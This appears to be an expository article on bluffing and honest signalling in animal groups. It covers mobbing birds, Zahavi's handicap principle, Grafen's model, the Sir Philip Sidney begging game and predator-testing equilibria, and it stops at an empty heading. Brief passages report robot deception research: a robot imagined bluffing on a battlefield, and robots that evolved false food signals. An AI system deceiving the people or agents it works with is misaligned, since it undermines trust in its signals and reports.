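# When bluffing pays in cooperating groups: the handicap principle, dishonest signals and group size

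## Signals, bluffs and group defence

Small birds that find a hawk or an owl at rest often gather round it, call loudly and dive at it until it moves away, instead of fleeing. Biologists call this mobbing. If the predator lunges, a strong, agile bird will probably dodge but a weak one probably will not, so mobbing is a modest risk only for strong birds. Why would a weak bird join the mob anyway, and when does the group benefit from its joining?

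Justin Davis and Ronald Arkin, roboticists at Georgia Tech, studied this question with a computer simulation in 2012. In *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis (2012) modelled the Arabian babbler, a songbird of the Israeli desert whose survival depends on driving off larger predators. Arkin reports in *Robots that Need to Mislead* that bluffing was the best strategy when adding bluffers brought the mob to the minimum size needed to make the predator flee. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest mortality because the punishment for bluffing was high.

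### Mobbing

Carlson and Griesser, in *Mobbing in animals*, define mobbing as approaching and harassing a predator with conspicuous, stereotyped movements, calls or both. In predator inspection, by contrast, an animal approaches only to look. Mobbing birds flick their tails and wings, raise their crests, and dart towards the predator and back. Some species call from a distance without ever touching the predator, while red-winged starlings make contact. Honeybees surround a wasp and can raise the temperature around it to 47°C. Of the 337 papers that Carlson and Griesser reviewed, 245 dealt with birds, so general claims about mobbing are based mostly on birds.

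Mobbers risk injury or death from the predator or, rarely, from a collision with another mobber. Mobbing also takes energy and time away from feeding, and the noise can attract other predators. How often mobbers die is largely unknown because, despite many anecdotes, there are few counts from the wild. In a long-term study of Siberian jays, observers saw five mobbing events in 2,300 field days, too few to estimate the risk. They saw no deaths during these events, although hawks and owls account for 95% of adult deaths in the species. Modellers must therefore largely assume a weak mobber's chance of dying.

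Researchers have proposed several reasons why the predator leaves, and these have different implications for bluffing. One is that calling prey take away the surprise an ambush hunter depends on. Carlson and Slabbekoorn (2025), in *A cross-taxonomic explanatory framework for mobbing behavior*, therefore expect mobbing to work best against ambush hunters. Consistent with this, a hunting snake becomes more likely to leave when squirrels mob it, while a resting snake does not respond. If loss of surprise is the only reason the predator leaves, a weak animal's call is as honest as a strong one's, because both signal only that the prey have seen the predator.

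The display may instead advertise the prey's agility or strength, so that the predator expects an attack to fail. Or the mob may threaten real harm, since some mobs do kill predators. In both cases strength matters to the predator's decision, so a weak bird can mislead it. A weak mobber bluffs only to the extent that the predator is responding to the mobbers' apparent strength, and not just to their alertness or the confusion a crowd creates.

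Success also depends on numbers. Carlson and Slabbekoorn note that hyenas drive lions away when they outnumber them four to one, and generally do not try when the ratio is below two to one. The smallest number of participants at which a group effort succeeds is its threshold. Against three lions, a ratio of four to one means twelve hyenas. Real thresholds are probably less sharp than the definition implies, and the chance of success presumably rises gradually as the number of hyenas grows from six to twelve.

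Larger mobs are also safer for each member, because the risk is spread over more animals and the predator has more trouble singling one out. Coomes, McIvor and Thornton (2019), in *Evidence for individual discrimination and numerical assessment in collective antipredator behaviour*, describe mobbing as a collective action problem, because everyone nearby benefits when the predator leaves but only those who approach it take the risk. An animal that could count the mob would therefore have good reason to do so before joining. They tested this on wild jackdaws in Cornwall by playing 15 recorded scolding calls near occupied nest boxes. The calls came from one, three or five different birds, at the same rate each time. Over 48 playbacks, five callers drew more recruits than one. Three callers clearly drew more than one only in the 35 trials in which the arriving birds did not scold; recruits that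 did scold attracted still more birds, which made the comparison less clear. Prey may thus have a threshold of their own. *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination*, a 2024 review, raises the possibility that joining a mob works like a quorum, with animals joining once enough others are calling.

### Signals and bluffs

A signal is an act or trait that exists because it changes the behaviour of a receiver, the party that reads the signal and responds. When a babbler calls at a raptor and the raptor breaks off its approach, the call is a signal and the raptor is its receiver. The rustle of the babbler's wings may also change what the raptor does, but it is not a signal, because wings would rustle whether or not any raptor heard them.

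*Go Big or Go Home* (Sanoubari, 2026), a course project from 2019, presents a very simple model of mobbing. Simulated wheeled robots moved about a floor one metre square, with a lamp as the predator. A robot that sensed strong light turned away and broadcast a call. Any robot that received the call answered it, and both then drove at the lamp. One answer was enough to switch the caller from flight to attack, so the threshold for starting a mob was two robots. When the calls had unlimited range, every robot joined in every run. Across all the ranges tested, an average of 83% of the robots joined in groups of ten and 63% in groups of three, contrary to the hypothesis that bigger groups would have lower participation. Because the lamp could not flee, these figures measure recruitment, not whether the mob would have driven a predator away.

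No robot in that experiment could bluff, because all of them had the same body and controller. A bluff is a signal of strength from an individual that lacks it. A weak babbler that dives at a hawk as though it could easily dodge is bluffing. In Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012), Arkin imagines a robot that bluffs when threatened on a battlefield by acting as if it could fight back when it cannot. According to Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, weak individuals don't bluff all the time because giving a signal is a burden, and a greater one for those who would fake it, which keeps signals honest.

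A bluffer need not intend to mislead anyone. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin use Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition of deception as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". They prefer it to definitions that require a deliberate act or an aim to manipulate beliefs, because it also covers the unintentional deception that biologists find in nature. They derive five steps from it. The deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the other party receives it, interprets it, and chooses an action under its influence. Their example is a grasshopper whose colour and shape resemble rock and moss. Its biology produces the colouring, and light carries it to a bird, which sees only moss and does not attack. The grasshopper needs no belief about birds at any step. Natural selection takes the place of a human liar's intention, since grasshoppers that birds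 overlook leave more offspring.

Because Bond and Robinson's definition includes the words "tends to", a bluff may get the bluffer killed on a particular day and still count as deception, provided that such bluffs benefit those who make them on average. A false show of strength that on average harms its maker and helps only the rest of the group is still a bluff, but it falls outside their definition of deception.

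Bluffing can work once without lasting in a population. To judge whether it will last, biologists ask whether it is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which is a strategy or mixture of strategies that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. The answer often depends on how a strategy's payoff changes with how common it is, which is called frequency dependence.

Babblers illustrate both ideas. When a sentinel warns of an approaching raptor, each bird can flee to shelter or stay exposed and call at the raptor, and if enough birds call, the raptor will probably not attack. *Do Arabian babblers play mixed strategies in a “volunteer's dilemma”?* treats this as a variant of a game in which every player wants a job done and would rather that another player did it. Take the simplest version, where one caller is enough. Calling costs a bird *c*, and if nobody calls each bird loses a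 larger amount *L*. Suppose that each of the other *n* − 1 birds hides with probability *h*. A bird that hides then expects to lose *L* × *h*^(*n*−1), while a bird that calls loses *c* for certain. The two choices are equally good when

*h* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

If *L* is ten times *c*, each bird hides 10% of the time in a pair and 56% of the time in a group of five. This mixture of calling and hiding is an ESS because whichever behaviour becomes rarer than the formula predicts does better, and so becomes more common again. Bluffing can also work better when it is rare, since a predator that seldom meets a bluffer has little reason to check.

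A babbler that hides while others call is a free rider, not a bluffer, because it withholds effort rather than feigning strength.

### Bluffing a predator and deceiving group-mates

A weak bird in a mob misleads an outsider, the predator. Its group-mates want the predator gone as much as it does, and they share the benefit if the bluff succeeds. An animal that deceives its own group-mates, by contrast, gains by getting them to do something they would not do if they knew the truth, and they usually lose by it.

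Some birds give mobbing calls when no predator is present. Carlson and Griesser describe greater racket-tailed drongos, which imitate the mobbing calls of several species at once and then join the mixed flock that gathers. Male superb lyrebirds imitate an entire mobbing flock during and shortly after mating, which keeps the female from leaving. Imitated calls can also be honest. A thick-billed euphonia that has met a predator imitates the alarm call of the yellow-green vireo, and the vireos that arrive have a real predator to mob.

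Robots can evolve to mislead one another in the same way. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. This happened in colonies of genetically dissimilar robots where selection acted on individuals. Colonies of genetically similar robots readily evolved cooperative signals instead.

Group-mates are harder to fool than a hawk that happens upon the flock, because they know much more about each other. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, argued that most primate groups are so intimate that any deception within them is likely to be subtle and infrequent.

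The same act can mislead both the predator and the weak bird's own group. Jackdaws respond to the number of callers, and a weak caller may well have as much effect as a strong one. Birds that join in response may go closer to the predator than they would if they knew how many of the mob were strong. If they recognise the weak bird as weak, they can discount it, and only the predator is fooled. Otherwise, the weak bird has also deceived its own side, and the strong birds may be harmed in the same encounter.

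### Three senses in which a bluff pays

"Bluffing pays" may mean that the bluffer is better off, that the group is better off, or that the gain lasts over repeated encounters with the same receiver. An invented example with five birds shows that one of these can be true when another is not.

Suppose a hawk normally leaves when mobbed by five birds that look strong, and a group has four strong birds and a weak one. If the weak bird hides, the other four mob the hawk but fail to drive it off. Each of the four then has a 5% risk of dying and the hidden bird has a 2% risk, so the expected loss is 0.22 birds. If the weak bird joins, the hawk leaves unless it attacks to test whether the mob is as strong as it looks, which happens with probability *q*. If it attacks, the weak bird dies and the strong ones escape.

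The weak bird is safer in the mob only if *q* is below 0.02. With the bluff, the group loses *q* birds on average, so it does better bluffing as long as *q* is below 0.22. With *q* at 0.10, the bluff more than halves the group's losses but makes the weak bird five times as likely to die as it would be in hiding. The benefit to the group does not by itself explain why a weak bird would join the mob. The bird might join if those it saves are its relatives or breeding partners, as Carlson and Slabbekoorn note that group-mates often are. It might also join if hiding were more dangerous than the example supposes. If the hawk searches the bushes and a hidden bird has a 15% risk of dying, the weak bird is also safer in the mob.

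Suppose the same hawk returns, and another weak bird replaces any that dies. Each attack that exposes a bluffer gives the hawk reason to attack more readily next time. If *q* starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.05 with each exposure, it reaches 0.25 after the third, and from then on the group loses more birds by bluffing than it would if the four strong birds mobbed alone and failed. The harm continues after the bluffing stops, because a hawk that has learned to attack mobs of five will also attack a mob of five strong birds.

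Andrews (2002) modelled a related conflict between the short-term benefit of deceiving others and the long-term damage to the deceiver's reputation. Imperfect deceivers often did better than signallers who were perfectly honest or perfectly deceptive. Andrews applied the model to human facial expressions and sociopathy, but a hawk may not keep track of other individuals as people do. For mobbing birds, the risk to reputation depends largely on the predator. Carlson and Slabbekoorn point out that some predators live alongside their prey all year, while others meet them only on migration. Predators in the second group have little chance to learn that a particular flock bluffs.

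## The handicap principle and what keeps signals honest

A flock has no long-term credibility to protect with a hawk that is only passing through, so if its weak birds signal honestly, something in the encounter itself must make bluffing a poor choice. Amotz Zahavi proposed the best-known explanation in 1975, in a paper about peacocks' tails and other ornaments. Biologists still argue over how much of his explanation is right.

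### Zahavi's argument and its early critics

Peahens seem to prefer males with showy trains, even though a train looks like a burden for a bird that has to escape predators. Darwin had explained such ornaments as a compromise in which males trade some safety for more matings. Zahavi thought the danger was the purpose of the ornament. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, recount how he compared the ornament to a test. A male with a long train has survived in spite of it and so is probably vigorous, while other males remain untested. A female that picks the longest train can therefore be fairly sure of a vigorous father for her young. Zahavi added that displays built for efficiency, such as many alarm calls, could not serve as markers of quality.

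The young, however, inherit the burden along with the vigour. Richard Dawkins remarked that by Zahavi's logic selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith, who helped to bring game theory into biology, pointed out that verbal argument could not settle whether the burden or the vigour would matter more. Three early mathematical models failed to support Zahavi's idea. In the first, choosy females lost out by producing offspring that carried the ornament. Maynard Smith then let only sons grow it, so that daughters inherited their father's vigour without the burden, but the idea still did not work.

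In models of this kind, a male either had the ornament or lacked it, regardless of his condition. In 1977 Zahavi suggested that males instead adjust their display to what their condition allows, so a weak male grows a short train rather than growing a long one and dying of it.

### Grafen's model

This second version turned out to work. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, described each male by three numbers. His true quality, *q*, is fixed and hidden from females. He can vary his level of advertising, *a*, from which females infer a perceived quality, *p*. A male need not consciously know his own quality. Grafen requires only that natural selection could have produced a different rule linking quality to advertising.

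Grafen makes three main assumptions about a male's fitness. It falls if he advertises more and nothing else changes, and it rises if females rate him more highly. The third assumption is that better males lose less fitness by advertising slightly more, relative to what they gain from being rated slightly more highly. Grafen also assumes that females do best when they judge males correctly. He proves that under these conditions there is an evolutionarily stable pair of rules, one for males and one for females, in which better males advertise more and females infer their quality exactly.

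He also proved a result in the other direction. Suppose a signalling system is stable, better males advertise more, and males gain from a higher rating. Then the signals must be honest and costly, and the cost relative to the benefit must be greater for worse males. From this he concluded that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap".

His worked example shows how the cost does its job. A male's quality is his chance of surviving at the minimum advertising level of 1, and each further unit of advertising multiplies that chance by *q* again. His number of mates is proportional to *p*^*r*, where a higher *r* means fussier females. If the worst male has quality *q*₀, the stable level of advertising is

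*A*(*q*) = 1 − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*₀).

With *r* = 3 and *q*₀ = 0.2, a male of quality 0.4 advertises at 2.7 and has an 8.5% chance of surviving, while a male of quality 0.8 advertises at 6.9 and has a 21% chance. If the first male also advertised at 6.9, he would get eight times as many mates, but his chance of surviving would fall to about 0.2%. His fitness would drop to about a sixth of its honest level.

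The worst male, who advertises at the minimum, has a 20% chance of surviving, almost the same as the male of quality 0.8. Comparing the survival of these two would barely reveal the handicap. Grafen warned against such tests because males that advertise more are also better males to begin with.

Grafen argued that signals need only be honest on average, because a receiver has to treat signallers alike if it cannot tell them apart. If advertising harms a few males less than it harms others of the same quality, those few will advertise like better males, and females will overrate them. Edible insects that share the bright colours of poisonous ones deceive predators in the same way, and predators go on avoiding bright prey as long as most of it is nasty. Grafen compares the effect of cheats to a tax on the meaning of the signal. Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*,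 later showed formally that a stable system can include some dishonest signallers.

Grafen reserves "bluffing" for a related case, in which a signal is less of a handicap to the signaller than the receiver has reason to think. For example, a weak bird that knows of a hole in the thicket just behind it can dive at a hawk more safely than the hawk could guess.

### The two-type case

The logic is easier to see with only two kinds of signaller, strong and weak, and a signal that each either gives or doesn't. Suppose that the receiver's response is worth *B* to any signaller, and that responding benefits the receiver only if the signaller is strong. Signalling costs a strong individual *c*_H and a weak one *c*_L. A strong individual will signal if *B* is more than *c*_H, and a weak one will stay silent if *c*_L is more than *B*. Honesty therefore holds when

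*c*_L > *B* > *c*_H.

With *B* at 10, the outcome depends on the two costs as follows.

| Cost to the strong (*c*_H) | Cost to the weak (*c*_L) | Strong individual's gain from signalling | Weak individual's gain from bluffing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 | −2 | Only the strong signal |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only the strong signal |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | Both signal, so the signal tells the receiver nothing |
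| 11 | 12 | −1 | −2 | Nobody signals |

Cutting the strong individual's signalling cost from 2 to 0 leaves honesty intact, because it changes nothing for the weak individual, the one with a reason to bluff. The cost that a bluffer would incur deters bluffing. Weak individuals don't incur it in an honest population, so someone who measured the cost of every signal given might find no cost at all. A high cost doesn't guarantee honesty either. When the cost is 9 for both kinds, the signal doesn't show which individuals are strong.

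In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom showed that the same holds when signals vary by degrees. They constructed honest equilibria with free signals for Grafen's game and for Charles Godfray's 1991 model of begging chicks.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Begging differs from a show of strength, because the signaller with the most to gain is the one in the worst condition. Maynard Smith reduced it to a simple game between a parent and its child. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan poet and soldier who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man despite a mortal wound of his own. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, set out the steps:

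1. Chance makes the child needy or healthy, and only the child knows which.
2. The child either signals, at a cost *c*, or stays silent for free.
3. The parent, which sees only whether the child signalled, hands over a resource or keeps it.

A child that gets the resource has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy child has 1 − *a* and a healthy child 1 − *b*, where *a* is the larger loss. The parent has a fitness of 1 if it keeps the resource and 1 − *d* if it gives it away. Because parent and child are related, each adds *k* times the other's fitness to its own.

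Giving the resource to a needy child costs the parent *d* and is worth *ka* to it through the child. The parent therefore wants to give to a needy child and not to a healthy one if *ka* > *d* > *kb*. The child counts the parent's loss as *kd*. A needy child gains by signalling if *a* is more than *c* + *kd*, and a healthy child does better to stay silent if *c* + *kd* is more than *b*. Begging is honest when both are true:

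*a* > *c* + *kd* > *b*.

Suppose *k* is ½, *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.3. If begging did the child no harm, a healthy child would gain 0.25 by it, even after allowing for its parent's loss, and a needy child would gain 0.65. Begging stays honest if the harm it does the child is between those two numbers. The harm is the same for both kinds of child, but the needy child gains more from being fed. The needy child is harmed only because the game assumes that begging harms every child equally. Begging would be just as honest if the harm were 0.3 for a healthy child and zero for a needy one.

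Honest begging may leave both parent and child worse off than no begging. If *c* is 0.3 and 60% of children are needy, the parent averages 1.15 under honest begging and the child 1.07, counting relatives' fitness at half. If the parent fed every child and no child begged, the parent would average 1.20 and the child 1.35. Johnstone (1999), in *Signaling of need, sibling competition, and the cost of honesty*, noted that analyses of begging had often found the same thing, with honest signals reducing fitness so much that parent and young would both do better not to communicate. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, computer agents that learned this game by trial and error mostly came to hand over the resource without any signal, within a certain range of payoffs.

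An honest equilibrium may also be hard to reach. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest begging could be an equilibrium, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. More successful strategies then spread for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest begging. When begging did too little harm to the beggar to keep everyone honest, populations were more likely to reach a partly honest state, in which some healthy children also beg.

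Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict*, simulated the evolution of begging and parental care in models of Godfray's type, in which need and begging vary by degrees, and found the signalling equilibrium unstable. This result does not apply to every begging game, since honest begging in the two-type game is stable once a population has reached it. But both sets of simulations weaken the inference that honesty evolved because it could be stable, since an ESS calculation like Grafen's does not test whether a population would reach the honest equilibrium.

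### The dispute over costs

The two-type case subtracts losses from gains, but the biologist Thomas Getty objected that signals in nature rarely work so simply. A male's chance of survival multiplies his matings, because a dead male has none. Suppose an ornament doubles a surviving male's matings from two to four, but cuts a strong male's chance of surviving from 0.80 to 0.60 and a weak male's from 0.30 to 0.12. The strong male loses more survival (0.20 against 0.18), yet his expected matings rise from 1.6 to 2.4 while the weak male's fall from 0.60 to 0.48. Grafen's condition allows for this because it compares each male's loss with his gain, whereas the usual summary says only that the weak lose more by signalling. Getty wanted biologists to abandon the handicap metaphor.

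Penn and Számadó want the same thing. They find Zahavi's reasoning circular, since he first argued that costly signals evolve because they are reliable and then that reliable signals evolve because they are costly. They also reject his claim that signals are wasteful. A display that gains a male more offspring than it loses him is an investment. They think Grafen misread his own model, which supports Zahavi's 1977 proposal rather than his 1975 one. Males in the model advertise despite the cost, and only up to the level that suits their condition.

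Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, put the objection into a general proof. A signaller asks for an amount *z* of some resource, and *ẑ* is the amount that the receiver would choose to give if it knew the signaller's quality. The signaller's fitness is the benefit of the resource plus a trade-off function, which stands for everything else that signalling does to it. For honesty, the trade-off must cancel the temptation to ask for more than *ẑ*. Close to *ẑ*, the signaller's fitness then comes to

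*B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)²,

where *B*(*ẑ*) is the benefit of getting *ẑ*, *D* is what the honest signal itself adds to or takes from fitness, and *ε* is any positive number. A signaller that asks for too much or too little loses *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)², and *D* has no effect on that loss. *D* can therefore be negative (a costly signal), zero, or positive, in which case signalling would be worthwhile even if nobody responded. Free and beneficial signals can also be stable when survival and reproduction multiply, as in Getty's objection.

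A signal can plausibly benefit its honest bearer. Számadó and colleagues cite measurements in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. In the simulations of *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, honest signals evolved to be larger than dishonest ones because they were also useful as weapons.

The proof has limits, some of which Számadó and colleagues acknowledge. It describes only small departures from honesty, and it cannot predict whether a population will become honest. It also doesn't account for the fact that a strong individual free to stay silent will do so once the cost of an honest signal exceeds its benefit, as the two-type case shows.

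Experiments fit the idea that the cost of bluffing keeps signals honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a signalling game played by people. According to a summary in *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023), players were honest whenever the trade-off differed between kinds of signaller, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable. *Why not lie? Costly signals enforce honesty in an experimental signaling game* reports that pairs of blue jays with conflicting interests deceived each other when signals had a low cost, and much less when the cost was high. This result seems to favour Zahavi, but raising the cost of a signal also raises the cost of bluffing, so it cannot show that honest birds had to bear a cost.

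Defenders of costly signalling accept that honest signals can have no cost. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues concede this but keep the mechanism, in which a signal costs more for those who would fake it. Honest signals cost little if the cost rises sharply just at the point where a signal would become dishonest, but if it rises gradually, everyone bears a cost. On this view, Grafen found costly signals because of the particular costs he assumed.

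Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, try to predict when honest signals will severely handicap the animals that send them. A bird's tail has a best length for flying, whether or not females look at it. If that length increases with quality, a poor male who grows a good male's tail ends up with one too long for his own body, a penalty for bluffing that good males escape. The more steeply the best length increases with quality, the more bluffing harms a poor male, and the less good males need to exaggerate by growing their tails beyond the best length for flight. With the model's other parameters set to 1, a male's exaggeration levels off at 1/*β*, where *β* is the steepness, so it is half a unit of tail at a steepness of 2 and two units at a steepness of 0.5. The peacock may have started from a weak link between tail length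 and quality, and the barn swallow, whose tail is close to its best length for flight, from a strong one.

Despite their different language, both camps accept that bluffing must cost more than the bluffer gains, and that honest signallers may bear little or no cost. Zahavi's claim that signals are honest because they are costly fails as a general rule, but his claim about what they would cost a cheat holds if that cost is weighed against the benefit. Számadó, Zachar and Penn describe this in terms of a signalling trade-off, meaning how a signal's costs and benefits change together as an individual signals more. They expect dishonesty wherever strong and weak individuals face the same trade-off. For example, if poisonous and edible butterflies face the same trade-off in growing a wing pattern, the edible ones will probably copy it.

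### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals seem to need no deterrent because a weak individual cannot produce them. Biologists call these index signals. A spider that shakes its web at a rival shows its weight, because a heavier spider shakes the web more and every spider does best to shake as hard as it can. The depth of a red deer's roar depends on the length of its neck, which correlates with body size and so with fighting ability.

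Chisausky and colleagues doubt that many of these signals are impossible to fake. Stags could in principle evolve longer necks without becoming better fighters, but the longer necks would probably harm them more than the deeper roars would help. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, reach a similar view from a model of how signals grow. They find that selection can favour a tight link between quality and signal because dishonesty reduces the signaller's fitness, so an index would be one way to avoid a bluff that does more harm than good.

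Diving at a hawk is a poor index of a bird's agility, because a slow bird can dive too. Dodging the hawk's strike is a much better index, but the hawk has to strike to see it.

### Production costs and costs that receivers impose

A signaller bears production costs, such as the energy and feeding time that mobbing takes, whatever the receiver does. Other costs depend on how the receiver responds. Paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominulus* signal their fighting ability with black facial spots that are more or less broken. These markings probably have almost no production cost, but a poor fighter with the markings of a good one suffers more aggression from other wasps, as Chisausky and colleagues describe.

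Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that costs of this kind can keep a signal honest even when anyone can produce it for free. In his model, as Grafen summarises it, two animals, each either strong or weak, contest a resource, and each first gives signal A or signal B. At equilibrium the strong give A and the weak give B. If both give the same signal, they fight. If the signals differ, the weak animal flees. A weak animal that gave A would frighten off weak opponents, but strong ones would attack it at once. With suitable payoffs, it would lose more from those attacks than it gained from frightening off the weak.

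Biologists disagree about whether such cases fall under the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó exclude honesty that rests on punishment. Chisausky and colleagues include it, reasoning that a signaller weighs a cost the same way wherever it comes from. Either way, the cost is hard to measure in the wild, because honest animals do not incur it. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, argues that researchers must make an animal's signal unreliable and then measure what happens to the animal.

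The main danger to a weak bird in a mob comes from the receiver of its signal, the hawk, which could attack and kill it. The weak bird may also tire sooner than a strong one. Grafen analyses a close parallel in antelopes that leap high while fleeing a lion. Leaping slows any antelope down, and it is more dangerous for a poor athlete because the lion may attack anyway. Neither predator has to know which animal is bluffing or intend to punish it, because the same attack is much more dangerous to a slow bird than to an agile one that can dodge.

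The made-up hawk example in the previous section fits the two-type condition. For the weak bird, *B* is the 2% risk of hiding and *c*_L is *q*, the chance that the hawk attacks. For the strong birds, *c*_H is zero.

In Grafen's example, a false signal harms a poor male however females behave, but joining a mob is dangerous for a weak bird only while hawks sometimes attack mobs. Attacking is a form of testing, because the hawk spends energy and risks injury to check the signal. If weak birds never join, every bird in the mob can dodge, and the hawk catches nothing. Hawks then have little reason to keep attacking, and once they stop, almost nothing deters a weak bird from joining.

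## How a minority of bluffers can persist

If hawks stopped attacking mobs, many weak birds would join them. A hawk that attacked would then often catch a bird too slow to dodge, and attacking would be worthwhile again. A population could instead settle into a mixture, with some weak birds bluffing and hawks attacking some of the time. Bluffing can also persist without any attacks, if it is less of a burden for some individuals than for others.

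### Honest on average

Grafen proved that stable signals are honest in a population where a single rule links every male's quality to his advertising. In 1993, Johnstone and Grafen showed that the handicap principle cannot completely rule out dishonesty if signallers at equilibrium follow several different rules. They concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

Signallers might follow different rules because signalling harms some of them less. The Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a parent decides whether to feed a child that may be needy or healthy, illustrates this. With the payoffs used earlier, food is worth 0.65 to a needy child and 0.25 to a healthy one, after allowing for the parent's loss. Suppose that 30% of children are needy, and that begging reduces the payoff by 0.3 for most children but by only 0.1 for a few, perhaps because their nest is well hidden from predators.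 Most children then beg only when they are needy, but the few that lose only 0.1 always beg, because food is worth more than that to them even when they are healthy.

The parent can't tell needy beggars from healthy ones. It gains 0.1 by feeding a needy child and loses 0.1 by feeding a healthy one, so it does best to feed every beggar as long as more than half of them are needy. If 10% of children live in hidden nests, 30 out of every 100 children beg because they are needy and 7 beg although they are healthy. A parent that ignored all begging would avoid losing 0.7 on the healthy beggars but give up the 3.0 it gains from feeding the needy ones. Parents would stop responding only if more than 43% of children lived in hidden nests.

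How rare cheats must be therefore depends on how much the receiver loses by responding to a cheat compared with what it gains by responding to an honest signaller. If feeding a healthy child harmed the parent three times as much as feeding a needy one helped it, parents would stop feeding beggars once a quarter of them were healthy. Below that limit, cheats still harm the parent, but ignoring the signal would harm it more.

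Hamblin and Hurd (2009), in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?*, re-examined Johnstone and Grafen's version of the game, in which most signallers are honest and a small minority cheat. They used genetic algorithms, programs that hold a population of strategies, copy the more successful ones and alter some of the copies at random. They found another stable solution, in which nobody signals and every donor gives away the resource. This solution is a set of strategies, because a donor's response to signals makes no difference when nobody signals. Players do better under it than under the mostly honest system, and random populations were far more likely to evolve to it.

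Johnstone and Grafen's equilibrium is still stable given this result, but it is a less likely explanation for the dishonest signals that biologists observe, at least if signalling begins from random behaviour. The result also depends on donors being willing to give without any information. In the example above, 30% of children are needy, and a parent that fed every child would lose. If 60% were needy, the parent would gain and the silent solution would exist. The equivalent for a hawk would be to leave every bird alone whether or not it displayed, which makes sense only if most birds are hard to catch.

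### When the receiver can test

A hawk can do something the parent in this game cannot, which is to check. Suppose that it gains *V* by attacking a bluffer and loses *D*, in wasted energy and risk of injury, by attacking a strong bird. If a share *p* of the birds that signal strength are bluffing, an attack on one of them is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

on average. Attacking therefore pays once *p* is more than *D*/(*V* + *D*). If *V* is 6 and *D* is 2, hawks should start to attack when more than 25% of signallers are bluffers. This share is the ceiling on bluffing.

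The weak bird faces a similar calculation. Compared with hiding, it gains *B* by bluffing if the hawk leaves it alone and loses *K* if the hawk attacks. When hawks attack a share *t* of signallers, bluffing is worth (1 − *t*)*B* − *tK*, which is zero when

*t* = *B*/(*B* + *K*).

With *B* at 1 and *K* at 4, a weak bird does equally well by bluffing or hiding when hawks test 20% of signals. The number of weak birds that gain by bluffing falls as hawks test more often.

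The population is in equilibrium when bluffers make up 25% of signallers and hawks test 20% of signals, because neither side can then gain by changing its behaviour. If 40% of birds are weak and every strong bird signals, half of the weak birds bluff. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, notes that a mixture like this can arise in two ways. Half of the weak birds may always bluff while the other half never do, or each may bluff half the time. Hawks could not tell the difference unless they recognised individual birds.

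If being caught becomes twice as harmful to a bluffer, so that *K* rises to 8, bluffing declines only temporarily. While hawks still test 20% of signals, bluffing loses a weak bird 0.8 on average, so fewer weak birds try it. But once bluffers fall below 25% of signallers, hawks lose by attacking, so they attack less often. At the new equilibrium, hawks test 11% of signals and bluffers again make up 25% of signallers.

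The harsher penalty makes hawks test less often, because the testing rate has to leave weak birds indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. It doesn't change the share of bluffers, which has to leave hawks indifferent between testing and not testing and so depends only on *V* and *D*. Making bluffers a more valuable catch would reduce bluffing. If *V* rose from 6 to 14, the maximum share of bluffers would fall to 12.5%. A harsher penalty also helps the strong birds, because hawks attack them as often as they attack bluffers and would therefore attack both less.

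The outcome also depends on how many weak birds there are. In the following cases, *B* is 1 and every strong bird signals.

| *V* | *D* | *K* | Weak birds in the population | Bluffers among signallers | Signals that hawks test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 40% | 25% | 11% |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 80% | 75% | 20% |

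In the third case, the proportion of weak birds is below the ceiling. Even if all of them bluff, a hawk would lose an average of 0.4 per attack, so it never attacks and every weak bird bluffs safely. Since nothing deters bluffing, it stays rare only because weak birds are rare.

In the last two cases, a mistake harms the hawk three times as much as a successful attack benefits it, which raises the ceiling to 75%. When 70% of the birds are weak, most displays of strength are false, but the hawk still does best to believe them. The ceiling is above one half whenever *D* is greater than *V*, so the theory does not require bluffers to be a minority. Signals only have to be true often enough that ignoring them is the worse choice, so "honest on average" is misleading if it means that most signals are true.

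Any loss the hawk suffers from checking, whether it attacks a bluffer or an honest signaller, also raises the ceiling. If each attack in the first case used up one more unit of energy, *V* would fall to 5, *D* would rise to 3, and hawks would tolerate up to 37.5% of signallers being bluffers.

### Hybrid equilibria

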